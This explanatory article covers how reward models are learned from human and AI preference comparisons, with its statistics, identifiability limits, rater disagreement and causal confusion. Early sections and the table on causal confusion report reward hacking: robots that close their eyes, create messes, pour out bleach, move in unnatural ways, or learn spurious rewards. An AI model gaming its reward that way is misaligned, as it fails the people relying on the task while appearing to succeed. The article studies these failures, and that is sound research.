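# Learning rewards from human and AI preferences

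## Why a reward is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning gives an AI system a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. A judge is shown pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each. A program uses these choices to infer a numerical measure of how good a behaviour is, and the system then trains to score well on that measure. Researchers first developed the method with human judges, for robots and simulated agents, and later applied it to the language models behind chatbots. In many current systems, another AI model does the judging.

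The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. For example, a robot learning to clean a table receives an observation at each moment, such as a camera image, and performs an action, such as a small arm movement. A sequence of observations and actions is a *trajectory*. The rule the robot uses to choose its actions is its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. After each action the robot receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. In language model training, the policy is the model that writes the answers.

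In chess the reward is easy to specify because the rules determine who won. It is harder to specify for a robot cleaning a table, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper notes that the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors. Nobody knows which function of pixels and joint angles amounts to "clean", so a designer writes a rough approximation, and training maximises that approximation.

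*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes how a cleaning robot might earn high reward without doing the intended task, which is usually called *reward hacking*. A robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new messes to clean. If a designer notices that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

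*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a simple example of this mismatch. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Under the true reward, the attic is worth 1 and the other two rooms together are worth 2. A simplified reward gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. If the robot trains on the simplified reward and has to choose between the attic and the other two rooms, it picks the attic, which has the lower true reward. Here, hacking is possible exactly when there are two sets of rooms that the two rewards rank in opposite order.

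Writing a better reward by hand is hard. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, and the agent later meets situations they did not think of. Some of the numbers also have no good source. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) points to a study of simulated cancer treatment that set the reward for the patient's death at −60. An infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite number, with no clear reason to choose −60 over −600.

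In practice, people choose the numbers in a reward formula by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how researchers said they had designed the rewards in eight publications on self-driving cars. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with the learned driving. People who work this way are already judging behaviour, and adjusting a formula is a slow way to record their judgements.

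Language models now do much of this writing and revising, but the problem remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it, looks at the results and revises the code. Of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters, two of the paper's own authors, found all 9 unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much on walking and crawling tasks by hopping while facing backward and by rocking in place. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

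### Four ways to convey a goal

Instead of writing a reward, a person can show the robot how to clean the table, score its attempts, or pick the better of two attempts.

Instead of describing a task, a person can demonstrate it. The robot can imitate the demonstration directly, or a program can search for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores best, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The search has no unique answer because many rewards explain the same behaviour, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A reward that is the same everywhere, for example, explains all behaviour equally well. The bigger difficulty is that the person has to do the task well, often by controlling the robot. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, say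 that inverse reinforcement learning often struggles in robotics because good demonstrations are scarce. The standard form of the method also cannot get feedback on new behaviour, so according to Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, it cannot improve on the expert.

Scoring is less demanding, since the person only has to watch and then give a mark, say from 1 to 10. Marks also contain more information than choices, because we can work out preferences from marks but not marks from preferences alone. However, Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can give this extra information reliably. A user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) provides limited support for this doubt. Its eight participants frequently gave different ratings to trajectories with about the same true reward.

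A comparison needs no scale. A poster by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, *Interactive Robot Education*, describes it as the least demanding option, needing only a few bits of information from the expert. The evidence that people find comparisons easier is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people "in some domains", and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe the greater ease as an assumption. They generated six kinds of feedback from known rewards in ten simulated environments and trained agents on each kind. With error-free feedback, the kinds were competitive, and the best one varied with the environment. But the simulated rater sorted true returns into ten equal bins, which gave it the fixed scale that people seem to lack. The case for comparisons therefore depends mostly on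 how people judge, and much less on the learning algorithm.

The price is that each answer tells the program little. Suppose the reward of a behaviour is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$, and that behaviours A and B have features $f_A$ and $f_B$. A person who prefers A rules out every $w$ that fails

$$w\cdot(f_A - f_B)\ge 0,$$

which is one cut through the space of possible weights. A demonstration makes many cuts at once, because it implies that each action shown was at least as good as every alternative at that step. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured the difference. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards. With unlimited feedback the order reversed and comparisons left the smallest, since a person can compare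 any two trajectories, including two bad ones, and so order the whole space. The analysis assumes a teacher who never errs. A designer can also combine the two sources, as Palan and colleagues do.

Comparison becomes the only feasible option when a person can recognise good behaviour but can't perform it, write a reward for it, or score it consistently. The first two limits apply in swarm robotics, which motivated Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). The swarm has a collective task, and nobody knows in advance what each robot should do to achieve it. An expert therefore can't take a robot's place or write its individual reward, but can watch two attempts and tell which came closer to the goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.

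People's ability to recognize good behavior is also limited, because they can compare only what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, such as pressing a button, but at only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. Contact force does not show on video, and forward speed is hard to judge when the gait is strange.

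Wirth and colleagues distinguish between comparing actions, states and trajectories, which require different amounts of foresight. To prefer one action to another in the same situation, an expert has to foresee where each will lead. Comparing two states still takes some foresight. Comparing whole trajectories takes the least, because the expert can see the outcome, but the program then has to work out which moments led to the preference. These judgements are not interchangeable. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a chess move annotated as excellent ("!!") may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat and still leave the player in a poor position.

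### The loop

Most systems that learn a reward from comparisons go through the same five steps.

1. The current policy acts and produces behaviour: trajectories for a robot, answers to a prompt for a language model.
2. A selection rule picks pairs from this behaviour. For robots and game agents these are often *trajectory segments*, short stretches that the judge sees as video clips.
3. A *labeller*, human or AI, compares the two members of each pair. The record of the choice is a *preference label*.
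4. Supervised learning fits a *reward model* to the labels. This is a network that gives every behaviour a score, and fitting it means adjusting the scores until they predict the labeller's choices.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model. The new policy behaves differently, and the loop can start again.

An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. A reward model is therefore fitted to a small sample of judgements and supplies the reward for the rest. The model is an approximation, and step 5 optimizes against it as hard as it would against any hand-written formula. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that rewards learned from human feedback avoid the most obvious misspecifications, but that agents can still hack them.

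With human labellers, the procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). When an AI model replaces the human in step 3, it is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). The labeller is then normally a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. For video clips it is a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images as well as text. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a VLM compares two segments and returns 0 if the first is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 for no preference. The reward model learns from these labels as it would from a human's. The aim is again to reduce cost. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) reduces it further by having a small model label first and refer only the uncertain pairs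 to a more capable labeller.

Language models that write reward code replace the person who designs the reward, which is still a formula. An AI labeller replaces the person who judges the comparisons, so the reward model learns to predict a program's choices. Only measurement can show how closely those choices match a person's.

### Where the method came from

The statistics behind learning a reward from comparisons date back to 1952, when Bradley and Terry published their model for turning paired comparisons into scores. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way. Akrour, Wilson, Fürnkranz and their colleagues developed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 and 2012. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues applied comparisons to robotics, and Christiano and colleagues applied them to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI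 extended the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents RLHF as building on the earlier work in preference-based reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI, from the company Anthropic, introduced AI labels in 2022, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) places it at the end of the same line of work.

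The early frameworks differed in what a program should learn from a preference. In Akrour and colleagues' framework, it learned a score for whole policies. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program fits the score to the ranking, and the robot searches for a new policy that scores well and differs from those already shown. The program describes each policy by a list $\mu$ of the shares of time the robot spent in various sensor and motor states. The score is a weighted sum $w\cdot\mu$, with weights chosen so that, where possible, the preferred policy in each pair outscores the other by at least 1. The expert's patience limited the number of rankings to between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number needed by choosing the demonstrations more carefully. Its program considers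 all the weights that agree with the rankings so far and looks for the policy whose ranking should help most in finding a good policy. On two simulated problems, a couple of dozen rankings were enough.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, objected that judging whole solutions asks too much of the expert. They used pairs of short runs from the same starting state, mostly ten steps long. They also had no reward in the model. The expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run that looks more like it. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the expected distances of the two runs from what the target policy would have done, the expert picks the first with probability

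$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2-d_1}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the expert is. Two runs at equal distance give a coin toss. The experts in their experiments were programs built to answer in this way, so the results say little about people.

Fürnkranz and colleagues dropped the assumption that every pair of trajectories can be ranked. One course of treatment may be better than another on one objective and worse on a second, and an expert may decline to rank the two. The preferences then form only a partial order over trajectories, so averages no longer make sense. The researchers instead compare policies by the chance of doing at least as well as each given outcome. Suppose D is the best outcome, A is the worst, and B and C lie in between but cannot be compared with each other. One policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities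 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and another with 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first policy has a higher chance of B or better (0.7 against 0.5), C or better (0.7 against 0.2) and D (0.5 against 0.1), so it is preferable. This comparison doesn't require a numerical value for any outcome, but it cannot rank many pairs of policies.

Later systems mostly went back to a single score. One practical advantage, according to Wirth and colleagues, is that a program can use the score to evaluate new trajectories without asking the expert again. Such a score is guaranteed to exist only if every pair of trajectories can be compared. Christiano and colleagues let their labellers mark pairs as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data.

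## How comparisons become a reward function

Turning choices into a score takes an assumption about how the choices depend on it. Nearly every system uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues score a trajectory segment by adding up the rewards of its steps. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the sums for segments A and B, the chance that the labeller prefers A is

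$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\sigma(R_A-R_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $z=0$, so two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

For a language model, the items are two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt $x$. The reward model gives each whole answer one score, and the chance of preferring $y$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction, which replaces the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that produces a single number. Training only this last layer would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between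 the two answers' internal features, but in practice practitioners train the whole network.

### From likelihood to loss

The fit looks for the reward under which the recorded choices are most probable. Let $\mu=1$ if the labeller chose A and $\mu=0$ if the labeller chose B, and let $P$ be the predicted chance of A. The label then has probability $P^{\mu}(1-P)^{1-\mu}$. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to minimise:

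$$L=-\sum\big[\mu\log P+(1-\mu)\log(1-P)\big].$$

This is the *cross-entropy loss*. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, each term reduces to $\log(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))})$. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model without a separate reward model, minimises the same loss with a different expression for the score.

The slope of each loss term with respect to the score gap is $P-\mu$, so each label affects the fit in proportion to the reward model's prediction error. When the label is A, the slope has size 0.27 if the model gave A a 73% chance and 0.01 if it gave A a 99% chance.

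A tie is labelled $\mu=\tfrac12$, and its loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. $\mu$ can also take other values between 0 and 1. If eight in ten raters chose A, or an AI labeller puts the chance of A at 80%, then $\mu=0.8$ and the loss is lowest when A's score is higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, and only conflicting labels or a penalty on large weights stop the scores from growing.

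Rankings of more than two items usually go in as pairs, so a ranking of four answers supplies six. The six are not independent evidence, since one misjudged answer affects three of them. The Plackett-Luce model avoids the split by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the items and then the best of those left. For the ranking A, B, C it gives

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}},$$

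and with two items it is the Bradley-Terry model again.

### Wrong labels

People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, but under the Bradley-Terry model such errors become vanishingly rare as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that the labeller picks A becomes $0.9\,\sigma(R_A-R_B)+0.05$. A gap of 1 now gives 71%, and no gap can give more than 95%.

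The change matters most for wrong labels. The last two columns of this table show how strongly the label affects the fit when A has the higher score but the labeller picks B.

| Score gap | Chance of A, plain | Chance of A, 10% random | Pull of a wrong label, plain | Pull of a wrong label, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

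In the plain model, a wrong label affects training most where it is most likely to be a slip, and its loss grows without limit as the reward gap widens, reaching about 10 at a gap of 10. With the adjustment, the loss can't exceed $\log 20\approx3.0$, and the label has almost no effect at large gaps. But if the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair, the adjustment also treats a correct label as a slip, so the label does little to fix the error.

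Raters also differ in how often they err. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant in which each rater $u$ has a reliability $\gamma_u$ that multiplies the score gap, so the chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ is $\sigma(\gamma_u(s_i-s_j))$. At a gap of 1, a rater with reliability 2 picks the better item 88% of the time, and one with reliability 0.5 only 62%. Fitting this model gives less weight to comparisons from less reliable raters.

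### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes the total rewards of two equally long clips by the same amount. The difference between the totals stays the same, so the constant can't be determined from any number of labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same total to every policy and changes nothing. When episode lengths vary, it can change which policy is best, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, an agent on a grid loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal, so the best policy goes straight there. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the agent earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal.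 Comparisons of equal-length clips fit both rewards equally well. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers commonly force all episodes to the same length.

The problem is milder for text answers. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt can be shifted by a different unknown constant. This doesn't affect the choice between answers to one prompt, but an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

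The comparisons also don't determine the unit of reward. Doubling all the scores and halving the labeller's reliability gives the same predictions, so strong preferences reported carelessly look the same in the data as weak ones reported carefully. The Bradley-Terry model sets the unit by convention, as the difference in reward at which the labeller prefers the higher-scoring option 73% of the time.

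A labeller who never errs reveals even less. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An error-free labeller who compares outcomes ranks prize above safety above loss in both cases, so the labels don't determine whether the agent should gamble. Errors help because they are more frequent when two rewards are closer together. If all the rewards are divided by ten, a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers safety to the loss 73% of the time, and prefers the prize to safety 75% of the time if the prize is 1.1 and 71% if it is 0.9. With the original rewards, the last two figures are 99.998% and 99.988%, a difference too small to detect in almost any real data set.

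Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general result that noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones. They warn that this result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

#### Shaping

There is a subtler change to the reward that comparisons sometimes miss. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add its change at each step to the reward:

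$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state after action $a$ and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. This is *potential-based shaping*, which never changes which policies are optimal. Over a segment of $n$ steps the added terms telescope, as each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

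Only the first and last terms remain. For a whole trajectory, the last term is also zero, because the trajectory either finishes in a terminal state, where $\Phi$ is 0 by definition, or continues until discounting shrinks the term to zero. Shaping therefore changes the trajectory's total reward by $-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ has the same value in every starting state, all totals change by the same amount, and comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect the shaping.

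Shaping usually does change comparisons between short clips, because the clips can start and stop anywhere. Suppose a robot is walking to a door, $\Phi$ is minus its distance from the door in metres, and $\gamma=1$. In one clip the robot goes from 10 metres away to 8, and in another from 3 to 2. Shaping adds 2 to the first clip's total reward and 1 to the second's. If the totals were equal before, the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred rises from 50% to 73%. Two complete walks from 10 metres away to the door would each gain 10, so shaping would not change the comparison between them.

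Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible segments determine the reward of every possible step exactly. These comparisons include segments of different lengths, even an empty one. If all segments had the same length, the comparisons couldn't show whether a constant had been added to every step's reward.

### Do people judge by summed reward?

Clips carry this extra information only if people judge them by the reward collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues think they often don't. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward by the end of its clip, since the scrape lowers the second car's reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

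Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state $s$. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip with summed reward $R$ is

$$V^*(s_0)-\big(R+V^*(s_n)\big),$$

and the clip with less regret is more likely to win, by the same logistic rule. Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. A two-step clip that starts 5 steps away and ends 3 steps away has regret $-5-(-2-3)=0$. One that starts 3 steps away and ends 5 away has regret $-3-(-2-5)=4$. Their summed rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts a coin toss, while the regret model predicts a 98% preference for the clip that approaches the goal. When outcomes are uncertain, regret uses expected values, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even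 if the ticket wins.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination, a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep and small penalties for each move. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for coin tossing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The regret model described people's choices better than summed reward did, but neither described them very well: the typical probability given to the choice a person made was 57% under regret and 54% under summed reward.

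The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model when trained on about 18 to 90 preferences, but both always did so with about 180 or more. Part of the data came from a second round of collection, done only to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than acting at random without it.

The wrong model can still produce a good policy. When outcomes are deterministic, negative regret equals $R+V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$, which is the summed reward after shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns a shaped version of the true reward, known as the *optimal advantage*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites results that maximising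 the learned quantity still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. The hidden constant can prevent this when episodes vary in length, because a large enough bonus for every step again makes the total higher for avoiding the goal than for reaching it.

Summed reward remains the usual assumption. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), it appeals because it makes reward learning simpler and has a large body of research behind it. Computing regret requires $V^*$, which changes whenever the reward estimate does. Other models fall between summed reward and regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds the value of a clip's final state to its summed reward but doesn't subtract the value of its starting state, so a clip gets credit for starting in a good position. *SP3O* (2026) likewise adds an estimate of future reward, and argues that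 people need to know less about the environment to judge this way than to judge regret.

Much of the evidence for preference-based methods comes from simulated labellers that compare summed rewards, exactly as the usual model assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead simulates labels from regret over whole trajectories, which makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference.

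The dispute mostly disappears when labellers compare complete answers from a language model, because the two models coincide when both answers start from the same prompt and are finished. It still matters when labellers judge unfinished reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people then imagine where the reasoning will lead, which a sum of the rewards so far leaves out.

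### Cycles and raters who disagree

Giving each option a single score forces preferences into a consistent order, whatever the score measures. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both score gaps are about 1, so the predicted rate at which A beats C must be 88%. Single scores can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each wins two-thirds of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

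Pooled labels can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If three raters have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pooling is standard practice, and the reward model's input normally doesn't include who supplied each label.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fit to pooled labels ranks items by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which an item beats the others. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient with respect to each item's score is zero, so the item's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity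 back to Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. The result assumes that every item can have its own score and that the data are unlimited, so a real reward model follows it only approximately.

An option can win most comparisons and still produce less welfare on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. Suppose, with unit values made up for illustration, that 80% of users are well off and gain 1 unit if the chatbot leaves the information out, while the other 20% gain 10 units if it is included. Leaving it out produces an average gain of $0.8\times1=0.8$, and including it produces $0.2\times10=2$. But 80% of the labels are for leaving it out, so the fitted reward for that option is 1.39 higher. Even if users answer noisily, each according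 to a personal Bradley-Terry model, 58% of the labels are still for leaving it out.

A better fitting method can't solve this in general. If the 10 were a 2, including the information would be worth only 0.4 on average and leaving it out would be better, but error-free labels would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. The Borda ranking does match average utility when disagreement is pure noise with the same distribution for every item.

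Which answer scores highest also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average win rate of 70%, so B scores highest even though most raters prefer A. If C is removed, A wins. C could be just a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce near-duplicates.

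Raters in this example may also have a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A ranks first. If developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote, they get the *Copeland rule* instead, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. This rule picks A even when all raters are honest. Whether that is an improvement is debatable, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40%.

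In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much pooling can reduce average welfare. They assume that users have utilities between 0 and 1 and answer according to personal Bradley-Terry models, with a parameter $\beta$ that is higher for more consistent users. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any method, some population exists in which the best policy achieves at least about $\beta/2$ times the average utility of the policy the method finds. At $\beta=5$ that is a factor of 2.5. RLHF has a worse guarantee, and its worst-case loss grows exponentially with $\beta$ when training has to keep the policy close to its starting model. Nash learning from human feedback matches the best possible factor. It looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy can beat more than half the time on average, and it doesn't need a single score to do so. For the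 three-way cycle, that policy picks each option a third of the time. These are worst-case results, so they give little information about the loss in a typical data set.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling two criteria. They used a public data set from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The rate was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the spread, which penalises answers that raters judged in conflicting ways. The rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness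 comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. When answers were ranked by average score instead, models of this kind did worse than the ordinary model trained on both sets of labels.

An AI labeller can replace a group of human labellers with a single, consistent source of judgments. Fitting a reward function to these labels averages out random errors, but the function will treat systematic errors as preferences.

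### Right choices for the wrong reason

A reward model can also predict the labels almost perfectly and still learn the wrong reward. If the behaviour people like always comes with some irrelevant feature, a reward for that feature fits the labels as well as the intended reward does. This problem is called *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

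Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how severe this problem can be. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they generated 52,326 preferences from a known true reward and fitted a reward model to them. They then trained one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
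|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The model should have rewarded a smaller distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to reward a smaller signed difference between their positions. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference becomes negative past the mouth, so the reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the head. The learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones in all three tasks, so reinforcement learning was not at fault.

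High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on, because those pairs show the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs, while the policy learns to behave differently. Better data can resolve this ambiguity, unlike the hidden constant. A few labelled clips of a spoon behind someone's head would expose the error, but it is hard to know which clips to collect. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint velocities helped a great deal in the reaching task, but someone has to know that they are irrelevant.

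Asking labellers for their reasons is a more direct remedy. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a large box, but only ever sees a large red box next to a small blue one. The person's choices don't show whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because the box is larger" does. Their method turns the stated reason into a direction in the reward model's representation space, then splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the model to predict the person's choice from the part along that direction. The stricter of two versions also trains the model to give both trajectories' remainders about the same reward.

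The experiments used simulated cubes, with size and colour perfectly linked during training and the colours swapped afterwards. On the picking task, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit fell from 98% accuracy to 54% after the swap. The stricter version of the method, trained on two tasks, scored 82%, and 78% when only a quarter of the labels came with reasons. With camera images as input, the ordinary fit fell to 17%, far below chance, because it had learned to go by colour. The new method scored 71% when trained on two tasks and 96% on four. Some of that gain came from the extra tasks, in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue. Training on four tasks without any reasons raised accuracy to 53%.

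How training uses the reasons seems to matter. Hwang and colleagues tested a baseline that kept the ordinary loss and added a second one for a score based on the reason. It reached only 62% on the two-task version with swapped colours, against 60% without reasons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses reasons as a second target. Its reward model learns to predict both the preference and the reason labels that people recorded with it. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a program wrote both the labels and the reasons, and in the cube tests the reason was always correct. People may give vague or wrong reasons, and the method would then tie the reward to whatever they mentioned.

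## Teaching robots and game agents with few human comparisons

A person can compare roughly a thousand pairs of short clips in an hour, but an agent learning an Atari video game needs tens of millions of steps. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps, which is over 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. For each game, their labellers compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, about 0.5% of the total.

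Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a person making comparisons provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

How much this matters depends on who does the judging. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for hired workers and a single training run, but not for a household robot whose owner will answer perhaps fifteen questions. Researchers have therefore tried both to ask more informative questions and to learn more from each answer.

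### Choosing which pairs to show

If a reward model can already predict a person's choice with near certainty, the label adds almost nothing. To find more useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues use an *ensemble* of three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, and each model predicts which clip the person will prefer. Disagreement suggests that the existing labels are not enough to predict the choice, so the program shows the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

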